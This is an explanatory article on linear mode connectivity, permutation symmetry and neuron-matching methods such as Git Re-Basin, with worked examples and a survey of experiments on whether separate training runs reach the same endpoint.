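# Linear mode connectivity and permutation symmetry as evidence that training runs share endpoints

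## What it means for two training runs to end in the same place

Two trained neural networks of the same design have linear mode connectivity when every weighted average of their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, performs about as well as the two networks themselves. Researchers have found it between copies of one partly trained network that were then trained separately. They have also found it between some networks that started separately, after an algorithm reordered the neurons of one to match the other. Some have taken it as a sign that separate training runs reach the same endpoint, though the strength of that evidence depends on what counts as the same endpoint.

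### Weights, loss and random seeds

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers including the small ResNet-20, which has 274,000 weights, and VGG-16, which has 14.7 million.

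The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the right answers on some set of data. Training usually starts from random weights and lowers the loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD computes how to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, makes those adjustments, and repeats this with the next batch, many thousands of times.

The starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Many recipes also crop or flip each image at random, which is called data augmentation. The software generates these choices from a number called the random seed, so a new seed gives a new run of the same recipe. Training noise is the randomness that remains once the starting weights are fixed, mainly data order and augmentation.

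The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a point, in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss at that point is its height. A training run moves mostly downhill and ends somewhere low. Two runs with different seeds almost never end at the same point, and they usually end far apart. It is therefore more useful to ask how the loss varies between the endpoints than whether they coincide.

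### The barrier

Suppose two runs end with weights θ₁ and θ₂. For any fraction α between 0 and 1, the mixture αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ is again a full set of weights, and so a network that one can run and score. (Mixing weights is different from letting two networks vote, which leaves both of them intact.) As α goes from 1 to 0, the mixture travels in a straight line from the first network to the second. The barrier is the largest rise in loss on that line above the level of the endpoints:

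B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] }

Here L is the loss, or the error rate, on a chosen data set. Two networks are linearly connected if B is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues measured the error rate at 30 evenly spaced values of α and counted any rise of less than two percentage points as close to zero.

Papers differ in what they subtract from the loss along the path to calculate the barrier. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two endpoint losses, as above. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) instead subtracts the interpolated value αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂). If the endpoints have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss rises evenly from one to the other, the first formula gives a barrier of 0.2, because the worse endpoint is 0.2 above the mean, while the second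 gives zero. The two formulas agree whenever the endpoints have equal loss. They also agree at the midpoint, where Entezari and colleagues took their measurements after finding that the full maximum differed from the midpoint value by less than 0.0001.

A basin is a region of low loss within which trained networks are linearly connected. Because L is always measured on particular data, a basin is also specific to that data. The loss along a line between two networks can be flat on the training images but vary on others.

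### Curved paths between separately trained networks

When two image classifiers start training from different random weights, the networks on the straight line between their final weights usually perform badly. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) reported test errors of up to 90 percent, the same as blind guessing, halfway between two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For two newer designs, both residual networks, the worst errors on the line were 80 and 66 percent.

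The same work reported that a path with a single bend avoids the hill. Garipov and colleagues kept the two trained networks fixed and trained only the weights at the bend. At each step they picked a random point on the two-segment path and adjusted the bend to lower the loss there. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found curved paths using a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line, moved each one downhill at right angles to the chain, and inserted more wherever the loss between neighbours was still high. The training loss on the finished paths stayed close to its level at the ends, and the test error rose slightly.

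This is nonlinear mode connectivity (a "mode" is a well-trained solution). It is a much weaker property than linear mode connectivity, because only one straight line joins two networks, whereas a search for a curve can try an enormous number of routes and retrain at every point along the way. The search can also find different curves between the same two networks. When Garipov and colleagues ran it twice on one pair of VGG-16 networks, the bends in the two curves were 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 units between the endpoints.

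There is also some doubt about the 2018 evidence. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) found that the training script Garipov and colleagues released uses the same random seed unless the user changes it. Two runs of the unmodified script produced networks whose layers pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.45 and 0.98 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). With a new seed, the similarities fell to nearly zero, and the highest training loss on the path found by the one-bend method was above 1.15. The method of Draxler and colleagues also replicated poorly. In four attempts, the highest loss on the path ranged from about 0.5 to 1.6, compared with around 2.3 for an untrained network. Garipov and colleagues describe their networks as starting from different random weights, so the criticism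 rests on the released code, but it still makes the single-bend result less secure than its fame suggests.

The broader claim has more support. Tian and colleagues proposed a method that moves one network slightly toward the other a few layers at a time, rescales each layer to its original spread, and retrains briefly before the next move. It connected separately trained networks of more than ten designs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with extra tuning, the training loss along the paths never exceeded 0.006. The test loss rose along some paths because the procedure does not constrain it.

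In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (August 2026), Yao, Zhang and Tian extended the approach to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and a contrastive model, which learns to match photographs with captions. They joined one pair of networks of each kind. Training loss stayed below 0.04 on the diffusion path and below 0.09 on the contrastive path. They then had 41 networks along the diffusion path generate 1,000 images each from the same random noise. The results showed that networks along a flat path can still behave differently. By the standard measure of image quality, the networks in the middle generally did worse than the two at the ends, although their training loss was about the same.

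### Neurons in a different order

Permutation symmetry explains part of the rise in loss along the straight line between two trained networks. The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing what it computes.

The smallest case has two hidden units and all biases set to zero. In network A, the first unit computes ReLU(x) and the second computes ReLU(−x), and both have output weight 1. One of these is always zero and the other equals |x|, so the network computes |x|. Network B has the same units in the opposite order and also computes |x|. The incoming weights are 1 and −1 in A, and −1 and 1 in B. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both incoming weights 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

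Suppose the target is |x|, the data are the two inputs 1 and −1, and the loss is the mean squared error. A and B both have loss 0. The averaged network outputs 0 on both inputs, where the target is 1, so its loss is 1. A quarter of the way along the line, the output is half of |x| and the loss is ¼. The loss is highest at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1 by either formula, even though A and B compute the same function. Swapping B's units back turns B into A and removes the barrier.

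In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) write the general rule using a permutation matrix P, which reorders a layer's units. If the layer has weights W and constants b, and the next layer has weights V, one replaces W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ. This leaves the network's output unchanged because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result, and Pᵀ undoes P in the next layer. There are about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings for a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50. The random seed alone determines which of these equivalent versions a run ends in. *REPAIR* (2022) notes that two networks may have learned identical sets of neurons in every layer but have them in different orders. A high barrier between two networks that haven't been reordered is therefore poor evidence that they differ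 in any way that matters, so researchers look for a good reordering first.

The example also shows how a curved path can exist where the straight one fails. Suppose A and B each have a third unit with output weight 0. In A, this unit can become a second copy of ReLU(x) without affecting the network's output, and the first unit's output weight can then shift to it. The first unit now has output weight 0, so it can change to ReLU(−x) and receive the second unit's output weight. The second unit can then change to ReLU(x) and receive the third unit's output weight. The result is B, and the network computes |x| at every point on the path. Entezari and colleagues cite a more general 2021 theorem by Şimşek and colleagues. If a network of the smallest sufficient width has separate zero-loss solutions that are reorderings of one another, adding one neuron per layer connects them all. Large networks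 have many spare neurons, so a curved path between two of them may be due as much to those neurons as to any similarity between the runs.

### Three senses of "the same endpoint"

Two runs may end in the same basin, meaning that the loss stays flat along the straight line between their weights, perhaps after one network's hidden units are reordered. They may end with the same function, which requires the same output on every possible input. Or they may end with the same mechanism, meaning that the networks use the same features of the input in the same way to reach their predictions. Researchers usually know only that the two networks score equally well on a test set, which is easier to measure but does not imply any of the three.

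For basins, A and B above are enough. They have equal scores on any test whatever, and a barrier of 1 as they stand.

Changing one unit of A gives network C, which computes ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(−x). Like A, C fits the data points at x = 1 and x = −1 exactly, but at x = 2 it gives 3 where A gives 2. The loss on the two data points is flat along the straight line from A to C, since every network on that line fits both. So A and C share a basin, as measured on those data, but compute different functions. A barrier close to zero cannot rule out such a difference unless someone also tests inputs on which the two networks would disagree.

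Real networks differ even on the ordinary test set. Draxler and colleagues compared which images their separately trained residual and densely connected networks got wrong, and found that the errors overlapped by at most 70 percent. If two networks each misclassify 800 of 10,000 images and share 560 of those errors, they have identical accuracy, but on 480 images one is right and the other wrong. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network at least 40 percent of the way along the curved path, and the pair did as well as the two independently trained endpoints together. Averaging would not have helped if the two networks had given the same answers.

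Agreement on the training data is weaker still. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 97. When they trained it on a random half of all the sums, the network fitted that half early and the held-out half only much later, a delay known as grokking. When they changed only the split, so that a + b and b + a were always in the same half, the network still fitted its training half, but its accuracy on the other half stayed low across ten seeds. A network with low training loss may therefore have learned addition or only memorized the training sums.

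Two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and a direct connection from input to output. It can compute |x| as 2ReLU(x) − x, with a hidden unit that responds only to positive inputs, or as 2ReLU(−x) + x, with one that responds only to negative inputs. No test of outputs can distinguish the two solutions. The barrier between them is again 1, and permutation can't remove it because there is only one hidden unit. Whether the mechanisms count as different depends on how finely one describes a network's workings, and studies of larger models use different criteria.

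### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which the outcome of training depends on accidents of the run, such as the random seed or the order of the data. It matters to anyone who hopes to assure an AI system's safety through the way it is trained, because such assurance is a claim about the training procedure. If path dependence is low, developers can learn a good deal about the next network from a careful study of one trained the same way, and a dangerous tendency in one will probably recur in the others. If it is high, developers need to examine each network separately, and two laboratories following nearly the same procedure may get systems that behave differently under unfamiliar conditions. High path dependence may also have an advantage, because traits that form early may be more likely to last, which would make checks and corrections midway through training more useful.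 That is a further assumption, since outcomes could vary between runs even if early traits do not persist within a run. Writers on AI safety forums have cited connectivity in arguing about whether path dependence is high or low in language models. They are concerned with function and mechanism, meaning what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried and why, and the barrier does not directly measure either.

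## Copies branched from one partly trained network

One way to test for path dependence is to keep the first part of a training run the same and vary only what follows. Frankle and colleagues did this with a procedure they named instability analysis, which several later studies have repeated.

### The branching experiment

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start a network from random weights and train it for k steps.
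2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train each copy to the end of the normal schedule, with its own data order and augmentation.
4. Measure the barrier in error rate between the two final networks.

If the barrier is under two percentage points, the network counts as stable at step k, meaning that later training noise does not change which basin the run ends in. This threshold matches the small rises in error along the curved paths found in 2018. For each value of k, Frankle and colleagues averaged nine results, three runs from each of three initializations.

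With k = 0, the copies share their random starting weights but no training. Of the five networks, only LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, was stable at this point. Its error rose by less than one percentage point along the line. For the other four, error between the endpoints rose to the level of random guessing. These were ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, and the larger ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, trained on the much bigger ImageNet photograph collection.

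Branching the copies later in training removed the barrier on test images in every case. The table shows when each network became stable and how many test images it still got wrong then. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training | Test error then | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
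| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

The two ImageNet networks had slightly higher barriers on the training images than on the test images at every branching point. Judged by the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than it did on the test images, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branching point tested. For the three smaller networks, the training and test barriers were nearly identical, so the claim that networks settle early is best supported for those three.

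Copies branched later also have less time to separate, and copies made after the last step are identical. To test whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the length of a full run after the branch, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) reset to its starting schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the copies connect because of the state the network had reached by step k.

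Barriers also appear long before training ends. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, branched ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 and tracked the error along the line between the copies as they trained. A wide region of high error separated the copies branched at epoch 0 throughout their training. Copies branched at epoch 1 or 2 improved together at first, but within 10 to 20 epochs a barrier had formed between them, lower than the one for epoch 0, and it lasted until training ended. Copies branched at epoch 15 had only a slight barrier between them.

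Frankle and colleagues also applied the method to "lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks that can train to full accuracy without the rest of the network's weights. The sparsest subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable to training noise. In the larger networks, this required resetting the remaining weights to their values from early in training rather than to their initial values.

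### Connected copies are far apart and differ in function

Copies in the same basin still move far apart. When Frankle and colleagues branched ResNet-20 or VGG-16 at the point where it became stable, the distance between the final copies was more than half the distance a network moves over the whole of training. The figure was about half for Inception-v3 and a quarter for ResNet-50. At the branching point, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were also still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones.

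Singh and colleagues derived an approximation that helps to explain how such distant networks can be connected. If d is the difference between the two sets of final weights, and the loss curves in a similar way around both, then the rise in loss at mixture α is roughly

B(α) ≈ ½ α(1 − α) dᵀHd

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The rise is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals dᵀHd/8. If two networks are 10 units apart and the curvature along the line between them is 1, the predicted barrier is 100/8 = 12.5. If the curvature is 0.001, the predicted barrier is 0.0125. Copies can therefore be far apart with almost no barrier between them, provided they separated in directions that hardly affect the loss. The predictions were reasonably close to the measured barriers for ResNet-20, although the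 approximation leaves out higher-order terms that should matter at such distances.

Two copies with almost no barrier between them can still compute different functions. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original experiment, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) confirmed that the barrier for ResNet-20 falls close to zero when the copies branch two to five epochs into training. They then counted the test images that two copies labeled differently, and divided that count by the number expected if the copies' errors were unrelated. Copies in the same basin still disagreed, though less than copies in different basins, and the disagreement shrank the later they branched.

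Frankle and colleagues had made a similar count for their own full networks and found no relationship with the barrier. The number of images on which the copies differed stayed about the same for most branching points. Dividing by the expected number of disagreements can't explain the conflict, because each copy completes an ordinary run and should reach about the same accuracy whenever it branches. It is therefore unclear how much closer two functions become once their networks share a basin. In both studies, though, connected copies labelled some test images differently, so networks in the same basin can still compute different functions.

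Fort and colleagues also trained a network normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced it with a linear approximation and trained only that. The approximation can reweight the features the network has developed but cannot form new ones. When they switched after three or four epochs, the final error was at most a third of what it was when they switched at random initialization. To match an ordinary 200-epoch run, they had to train normally for 30 to 90 epochs before switching. Useful features therefore begin to form in the same period that fixes the basin, though the timing does not show that one causes the other, and they keep improving long afterwards.

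### Branched copies are not independent runs

The stable copies in the branching experiment share their starting weights and, except for LeNet, between 1.5 and 20 percent of their training, including every random event in that period. Descriptions of the experiment sometimes make the copies sound like unrelated networks. *Model Merging* (2026), for example, refers to "two independent training runs of the same network", though it adds that they start from the same initialization. Runs described as independent usually start from different random weights.

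Tian and colleagues call the confusion "a common pitfall in the literature" and find an instance in the 2018 work on curved paths by Garipov and colleagues, who reported a path between two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Garipov and colleagues had made both networks by fine-tuning (further training) the same pretrained network with different settings.

Suppose ten laboratories each train ResNet-20 from their own random seed and branch it at step 2,000. The finished copies within each laboratory will be linearly connected, but the experiment doesn't imply that networks from different laboratories will be.

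The result therefore supports path independence after the branching point and path dependence before it. The order of the data affects which basin ResNet-20 ends in only during the first few percent of training, when it matters even if the starting weights are identical. Some of that early dependence may concern only the order of the neurons, since Frankle and colleagues did not reorder them before measuring the barrier. The later independence was shown only for changes in data order and augmentation, because both copies trained on the same data with the same recipe.

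Averaging language models shows how much shared training history matters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averages of two or four separately pretrained models scored about 35 percent on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 33 percent and single models scored 56 to 59. The paper also reports averages of two to eight copies of one pretrained Llama model with three billion weights, each copy trained further on its own. These averages scored 39 to 41 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 24 for the original model. They did slightly better than an ensemble, which keeps every copy and combines their predictions.

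Developers now use such averages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 language models, describes a 13-billion-weight model made by averaging four copies that had finished training separately from one pretrained checkpoint. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also trained each branch differently, changing the data order, learning rate, batch size or optimizer. The branches moved in directions that overlapped only weakly, yet a mixture of two branches had a lower validation loss than either. The researchers had already averaged several checkpoints within each branch, so the gain did not come only from removing short-term fluctuations. However, they included only branches whose training loss stayed within 1 percent of the baseline's.

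Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are not always linearly connected. Some text classifiers fine-tuned from one language model end in separate basins. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that perturbing the weights early in fine-tuning leads to larger barriers than perturbing them later.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) ran a tightly controlled version of the branching experiment on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Paired runs were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, about 2 percent of the way through training. At that step, the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows of text in one run's batch. After that, both runs saw the same data in the same order. The experiment used three different inserted passages and eight seeds.

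The finished models in a pair were 44 percent as far apart as models from different seeds, but the barrier between them averaged 0.15 nats, compared with 4.93 between seeds. (Nats are the usual unit of loss for language models, and the finished models had losses of about 3.2.) Fifty steps after the insertion, models that had seen one of the two passages of ordinary prose predicted it measurably better than models that had seen the other. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. The distance and the barrier were also much the same for all three passages, one of which was random characters, so the row of text had a lasting effect on the final weights that did not noticeably depend on its content.

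This is an easier test of stability than the original, because the runs differ in only one row, whereas Frankle and colleagues changed the order of all the remaining data. A barrier of 0.15 is small only compared with the barrier between seeds, and it does not show that the models would pass a strict test for linear connectivity.

### Curvature, noise and the meaning of "connected"

Training may never move a network along the line between two endpoints, even if the barrier between them is low. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) argue in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that it usually would not, because training noise pushes networks away from places where the loss is sharply curved.

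Their simplest model is a valley with a level floor and walls that are steeper in some places than others. Let y be the position along the valley and x the distance from its centre line, and let the loss be

V(x, y) = ½ g(y)x²

where g(y) is the steepness of the walls at y. Along the centre line, x is 0 and the loss is 0 everywhere, so without noise nothing would push a network either way along the valley. Noise, however, keeps knocking the network part of the way up the walls. At any given distance from the centre, the loss is lower where the valley is wider, so the downhill direction points slightly toward the wider part. Averaged over many such knocks, the push along the valley is proportional to

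−T g′(y)/g(y)

where g′(y) is the rate at which the walls steepen and T is the strength of the noise, roughly the learning rate divided by the batch size. The minus sign means that the push is toward gentler walls. Physicists call this an entropic force. A narrow stretch of valley can therefore act as a barrier, even though the loss on its floor is no higher than elsewhere.

To look for the effect in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and joined them by curved paths, using the chain method of Draxler and colleagues. The loss was often lower along the paths than at the ends, a better result than Tian and colleagues got with this method. But the curvature rose sharply toward the middle of each path, as measured by both the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and its trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions.

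The researchers then placed networks partway along one of these paths and resumed training, moving each network back to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted toward an endpoint, sometimes even though the loss rose slightly on the way. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts for stronger noise. It was also faster with momentum and with the Adam optimizer. This is good evidence that the force exists, but only along that path. Without the regular corrections, the networks left the path and moved in other directions.

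Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the branching experiment with ResNet-20, and with the deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The rise in loss between the copies shrank quickly as the branching point moved later. Curvature also rose between the copies, and it still did so at later branching points, where the loss was nearly flat. They infer that differences in loss steer early training, while curvature matters more later, when a network settles into a particular region.

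The evidence for confinement is less direct here than on the curved path. The researchers measured the drift of networks only on a curved path, not on the straight lines between branched copies. For the straight lines, they compared the ratio of the highest loss to the lowest with the same ratio for curvature, and a larger ratio for curvature does not establish that its force is stronger. They describe networks as "effectively forbidden" from crossing an entropic barrier, meaning that a crossing is extremely unlikely but not impossible.

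If Di Carlo and colleagues are right, noisy training may keep two networks in separate parts of a basin even where a low-loss path joins them. The path independence that Frankle and colleagues found after the branching point would then apply to which basin a run ends up in, while later noise could still determine where in that basin it settles. Averaging two copies could also produce a good network that neither run was likely to reach by itself. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may also separate networks that generalize well from those that only fit the training data, but they leave that idea for future work.

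## Separately started networks after their neurons are reordered

Networks that start from different random weights share no training history, so a low barrier between them would be better evidence of a common endpoint than a low barrier between branched copies. The barrier is usually high, but Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, in wide enough networks, nearly all of it comes from differences in the order of their neurons.

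### The conjecture and the first evidence

Informally, the conjecture is that most solutions SGD finds would lie in one basin if their neurons were suitably reordered. Formally, it is that for some width h, every network at least that wide has a set S of solutions such that SGD ends in S with high probability, and every θ₁ in S has a reordering that leaves almost no barrier between it and any θ₂ in S. Read literally, this requires a single reordering of θ₁ to work for every θ₂. Experiments on pairs of networks test a weaker version, in which the reordering may depend on both networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) defines this weaker version separately.

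Entezari and colleagues proved that for two randomly weighted networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units, the hidden units can be reordered so that the averaged network's output is close to the average of the two outputs. Their bound on the error shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)). For MNIST images, d is 784 and the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound would take a network 2¹⁵⁷² times as wide. The theorem also covers only untrained networks, so it is not evidence about where training ends.

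Testing the conjecture directly requires searching through reorderings. Trying all of them is practical only up to about 16 hidden units, which have 2 × 10¹³ possible orders. For larger networks, Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, which proposes random reorderings and keeps those that lower the barrier. It made little difference when they aligned five networks at once. When they aligned only two, it removed the barrier between some MNIST networks with one, two or four hidden layers and lowered it for networks trained on photographs of house numbers. It did not help with VGG or residual networks.

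They therefore added an indirect test. They shuffled one trained network's neurons at random many times to produce a collection that satisfies the conjecture by construction, then compared the barriers within this collection with those between separately trained networks. Across more than 3,000 trained networks of various widths and depths, the two sets of barriers were very similar, both before and after the annealing search.

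Ainsworth and colleagues object that this similarity does not establish the conjecture, because separately trained networks could have barriers that no reordering removes but that are still about as high as those between shuffled copies. The objection is most serious for the deep networks. The barrier in training error between ResNet-18 networks was between 0.84 and 0.99 on all four datasets, close to the error of random guessing. When the barriers in both collections are that close to the maximum, comparing them reveals very little.

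### Three ways to match neurons

*Git Re-Basin* replaced random search with three matching algorithms. Each reorders one network's neurons to resemble another's.

Activation matching compares what the neurons do. Both networks process the same training images, and the algorithm records the output, or activation, of every unit in a layer. If zᵢᴬ and zᵢᴮ are the lists of activations on image i, it looks for the permutation P that minimizes

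Σᵢ ‖zᵢᴬ − Pzᵢᴮ‖²

Reordering does not change the size of either list, so this is the same as maximizing the total dot product between matched units. Suppose a layer has three units and the networks process three images. The table gives each unit's activations in brackets and the dot product for every pair.

| | B1 (4, 0, 0) | B2 (3, 2, 0) | B3 (0, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (4, 1, 0) | 16 | 14 | 0 |
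| A2 (3, 0, 1) | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| A3 (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 9 |

A1 and A2 both score highest with B1, but only one of them can be matched with it. Matching B1 with A1, the highest-scoring pair, gives a total of 16 + 9 + 9 = 34. Matching it with A2 gives 14 + 12 + 9 = 35, the highest total of the six possible orders, so the algorithm places B's units in the order B2, B1, B3. The sum of squared differences is then 5, compared with 7 when B1 is matched with A1.

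Matching a layer's units between two networks by their activations is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of several workers a different job at the lowest total cost. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, but standard algorithms find the best one quickly without checking them all. Each layer can be matched separately because reordering one layer does not change the activations in another.

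Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. For a network with two hidden layers, and so three weight matrices, this means choosing P₁ and P₂ to maximize

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩

where ⟨X, Y⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of two matrices and adding up the products. Both permutations appear in the middle term, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of the other. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this joint problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total within a fixed factor of the best (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP).

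Their approximation handles one layer at a time. With the other layers fixed, the best order for layer ℓ is an ordinary assignment problem whose table of scores is

W_ℓᴬP_{ℓ−1}(W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀP_{ℓ+1}W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ

The first term compares the units' incoming weights and the second compares their outgoing weights. The algorithm solves this problem for each layer, taking the layers in random order, and repeats until nothing changes. It always stops, because every change raises the total and the number of possible orderings of the units is finite. But it may miss the best ordering if further improvement requires changing two layers at once.

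A small example shows why the outgoing weights matter. Suppose two linear networks, A and B, both compute almost exactly x. In each, the first layer has two units with incoming weights 1 and 1 + ε, where ε is tiny, but A's output depends only on the first unit and B's only on the second. An algorithm that compares only incoming weights leaves the units in their original order, and the averaged network computes about x/2. Weight matching swaps B's units, and the average computes almost exactly x.

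Repeated passes over the layers improve the match in large networks too. For two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, the averaged network classified about 7 percent of images correctly after one pass and 51 percent after the algorithm finished. Matching took 33 seconds. In a few tests that matched a network to a shuffled copy of itself, the algorithm recovered the exact shuffle within three or four passes.

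The third method learns the reordering by lowering the loss of the averaged network. Gradient descent can't adjust a permutation, because a permutation can't change by a tiny amount, so the method keeps an auxiliary set of weights that can change freely. At each step, it finds the reordering of B closest to the auxiliary weights, averages the reordered B with A, and computes the gradient of the averaged network's loss. It then applies that gradient to the auxiliary weights as if it had not rounded them to a reordering of B, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The auxiliary weights start at A's values, so the first reordering is the one weight matching would choose. This method gave the lowest barriers, though usually not by much, and was by far the slowest.

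### Results on trained networks

Ainsworth and colleagues started the networks in each pair from different random weights and trained them on the data in different orders. For MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, all three methods removed the barrier. After weight matching or the learned method, the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 networks of standard width stayed disconnected after weight matching. The barrier fell as the layers became wider, and it reached zero at 32 times the standard width. This was the first demonstration of a zero barrier between separately trained residual networks. Widening every layer 32 times multiplies the number of weights by roughly 1,000, to about 280 million. The result is therefore good evidence for the conjecture, which concerns sufficiently wide networks, but much weaker evidence about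 networks of the size people normally train for this task.

On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67 percent. The averaged network reached 51 percent accuracy, far below the 76 percent that ResNet-50 reached in the branching experiment. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that wider networks would also connect on ImageNet, but they did not test this.

They also looked for connectivity during training, using fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found none early on, and the barrier after matching fell only gradually. This may be partly because the search missed a suitable reordering. They cite concurrent work by Benzing and colleagues, who applied a reordering found at the end of training to the networks' initial weights and found that those were connected too.

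In another experiment, the researchers trained two ResNet-20 networks on different parts of CIFAR-100. One got 20 percent of the images from the first 50 classes and 80 percent of those from the other 50, and the second got the remaining images. After weight matching, some mixtures of their weights had a lower test loss on all 100 classes than either network alone, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The mixtures were not more accurate, however, and they did worse than an ensemble of the two networks or a single network trained on all the data. Reordering can therefore make networks with different strengths compatible enough to average, so a successful merge is not a sign that the originals had learned the same things.

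The paper's list of known failures includes ConvNeXt, a convolutional design with relatively few permutation symmetries, and VGG networks trained on MNIST. It also includes fully connected networks trained on MNIST when the learning rate is too low for SGD or too high for Adam. These last networks have the same architecture and data as in the successful experiments, and only the training settings differ.

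### Two perfect solutions that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks by hand to show that connectivity cannot come from the architecture alone. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The correct label is positive in the quarter of the square where x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Both networks have two hidden layers of two units each, and both label every point correctly.

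Network A checks x₂ in its first hidden layer and x₁ in its second. Its first layer computes 1 − x₁, which is never negative inside the square and so passes through ReLU unchanged, and ReLU(−x₂). Its second layer turns these into ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂). Network B does the same work in the opposite order, computing ReLU(x₁) and x₂ + 1 in the first layer and ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂) in the second. The output of both is

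f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)

which is zero in the positive quarter and negative elsewhere. A and B therefore compute the same function everywhere on the square.

Each hidden layer has two possible orders, so there are four ways to reorder B. In two of them, the first-layer weights of A and B cancel when averaged, and the midpoint network outputs −1 for every input, so it mislabels the whole positive quarter. In the other two, the midpoint network outputs −ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which labels a point positive whenever x₁ is less than x₂. That region is half the square, twice as much as it should be. In all four cases the midpoint network is wrong on a quarter of all points, so the barrier in error rate is at least 0.25. Permutation only reorders neurons within a layer, so it can't move a computation from one layer to another.

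This does not contradict the conjecture, which is only about solutions that SGD finds. But if an architecture allows perfect solutions that no reordering connects, then where trained networks do connect, the training method must be avoiding such pairs. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that linear connectivity is a property of training procedures, and they note that nobody has worked out how training produces it. They also expect the same trick to work inside larger networks, such as residual networks with some layers set to pass their input through unchanged.

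A and B compute the same function by different mechanisms, like the two ways of computing |x| with one hidden unit, and the barrier between them reflects that difference. A low barrier between trained networks is therefore some evidence that they do not carry out the same steps in a different order.

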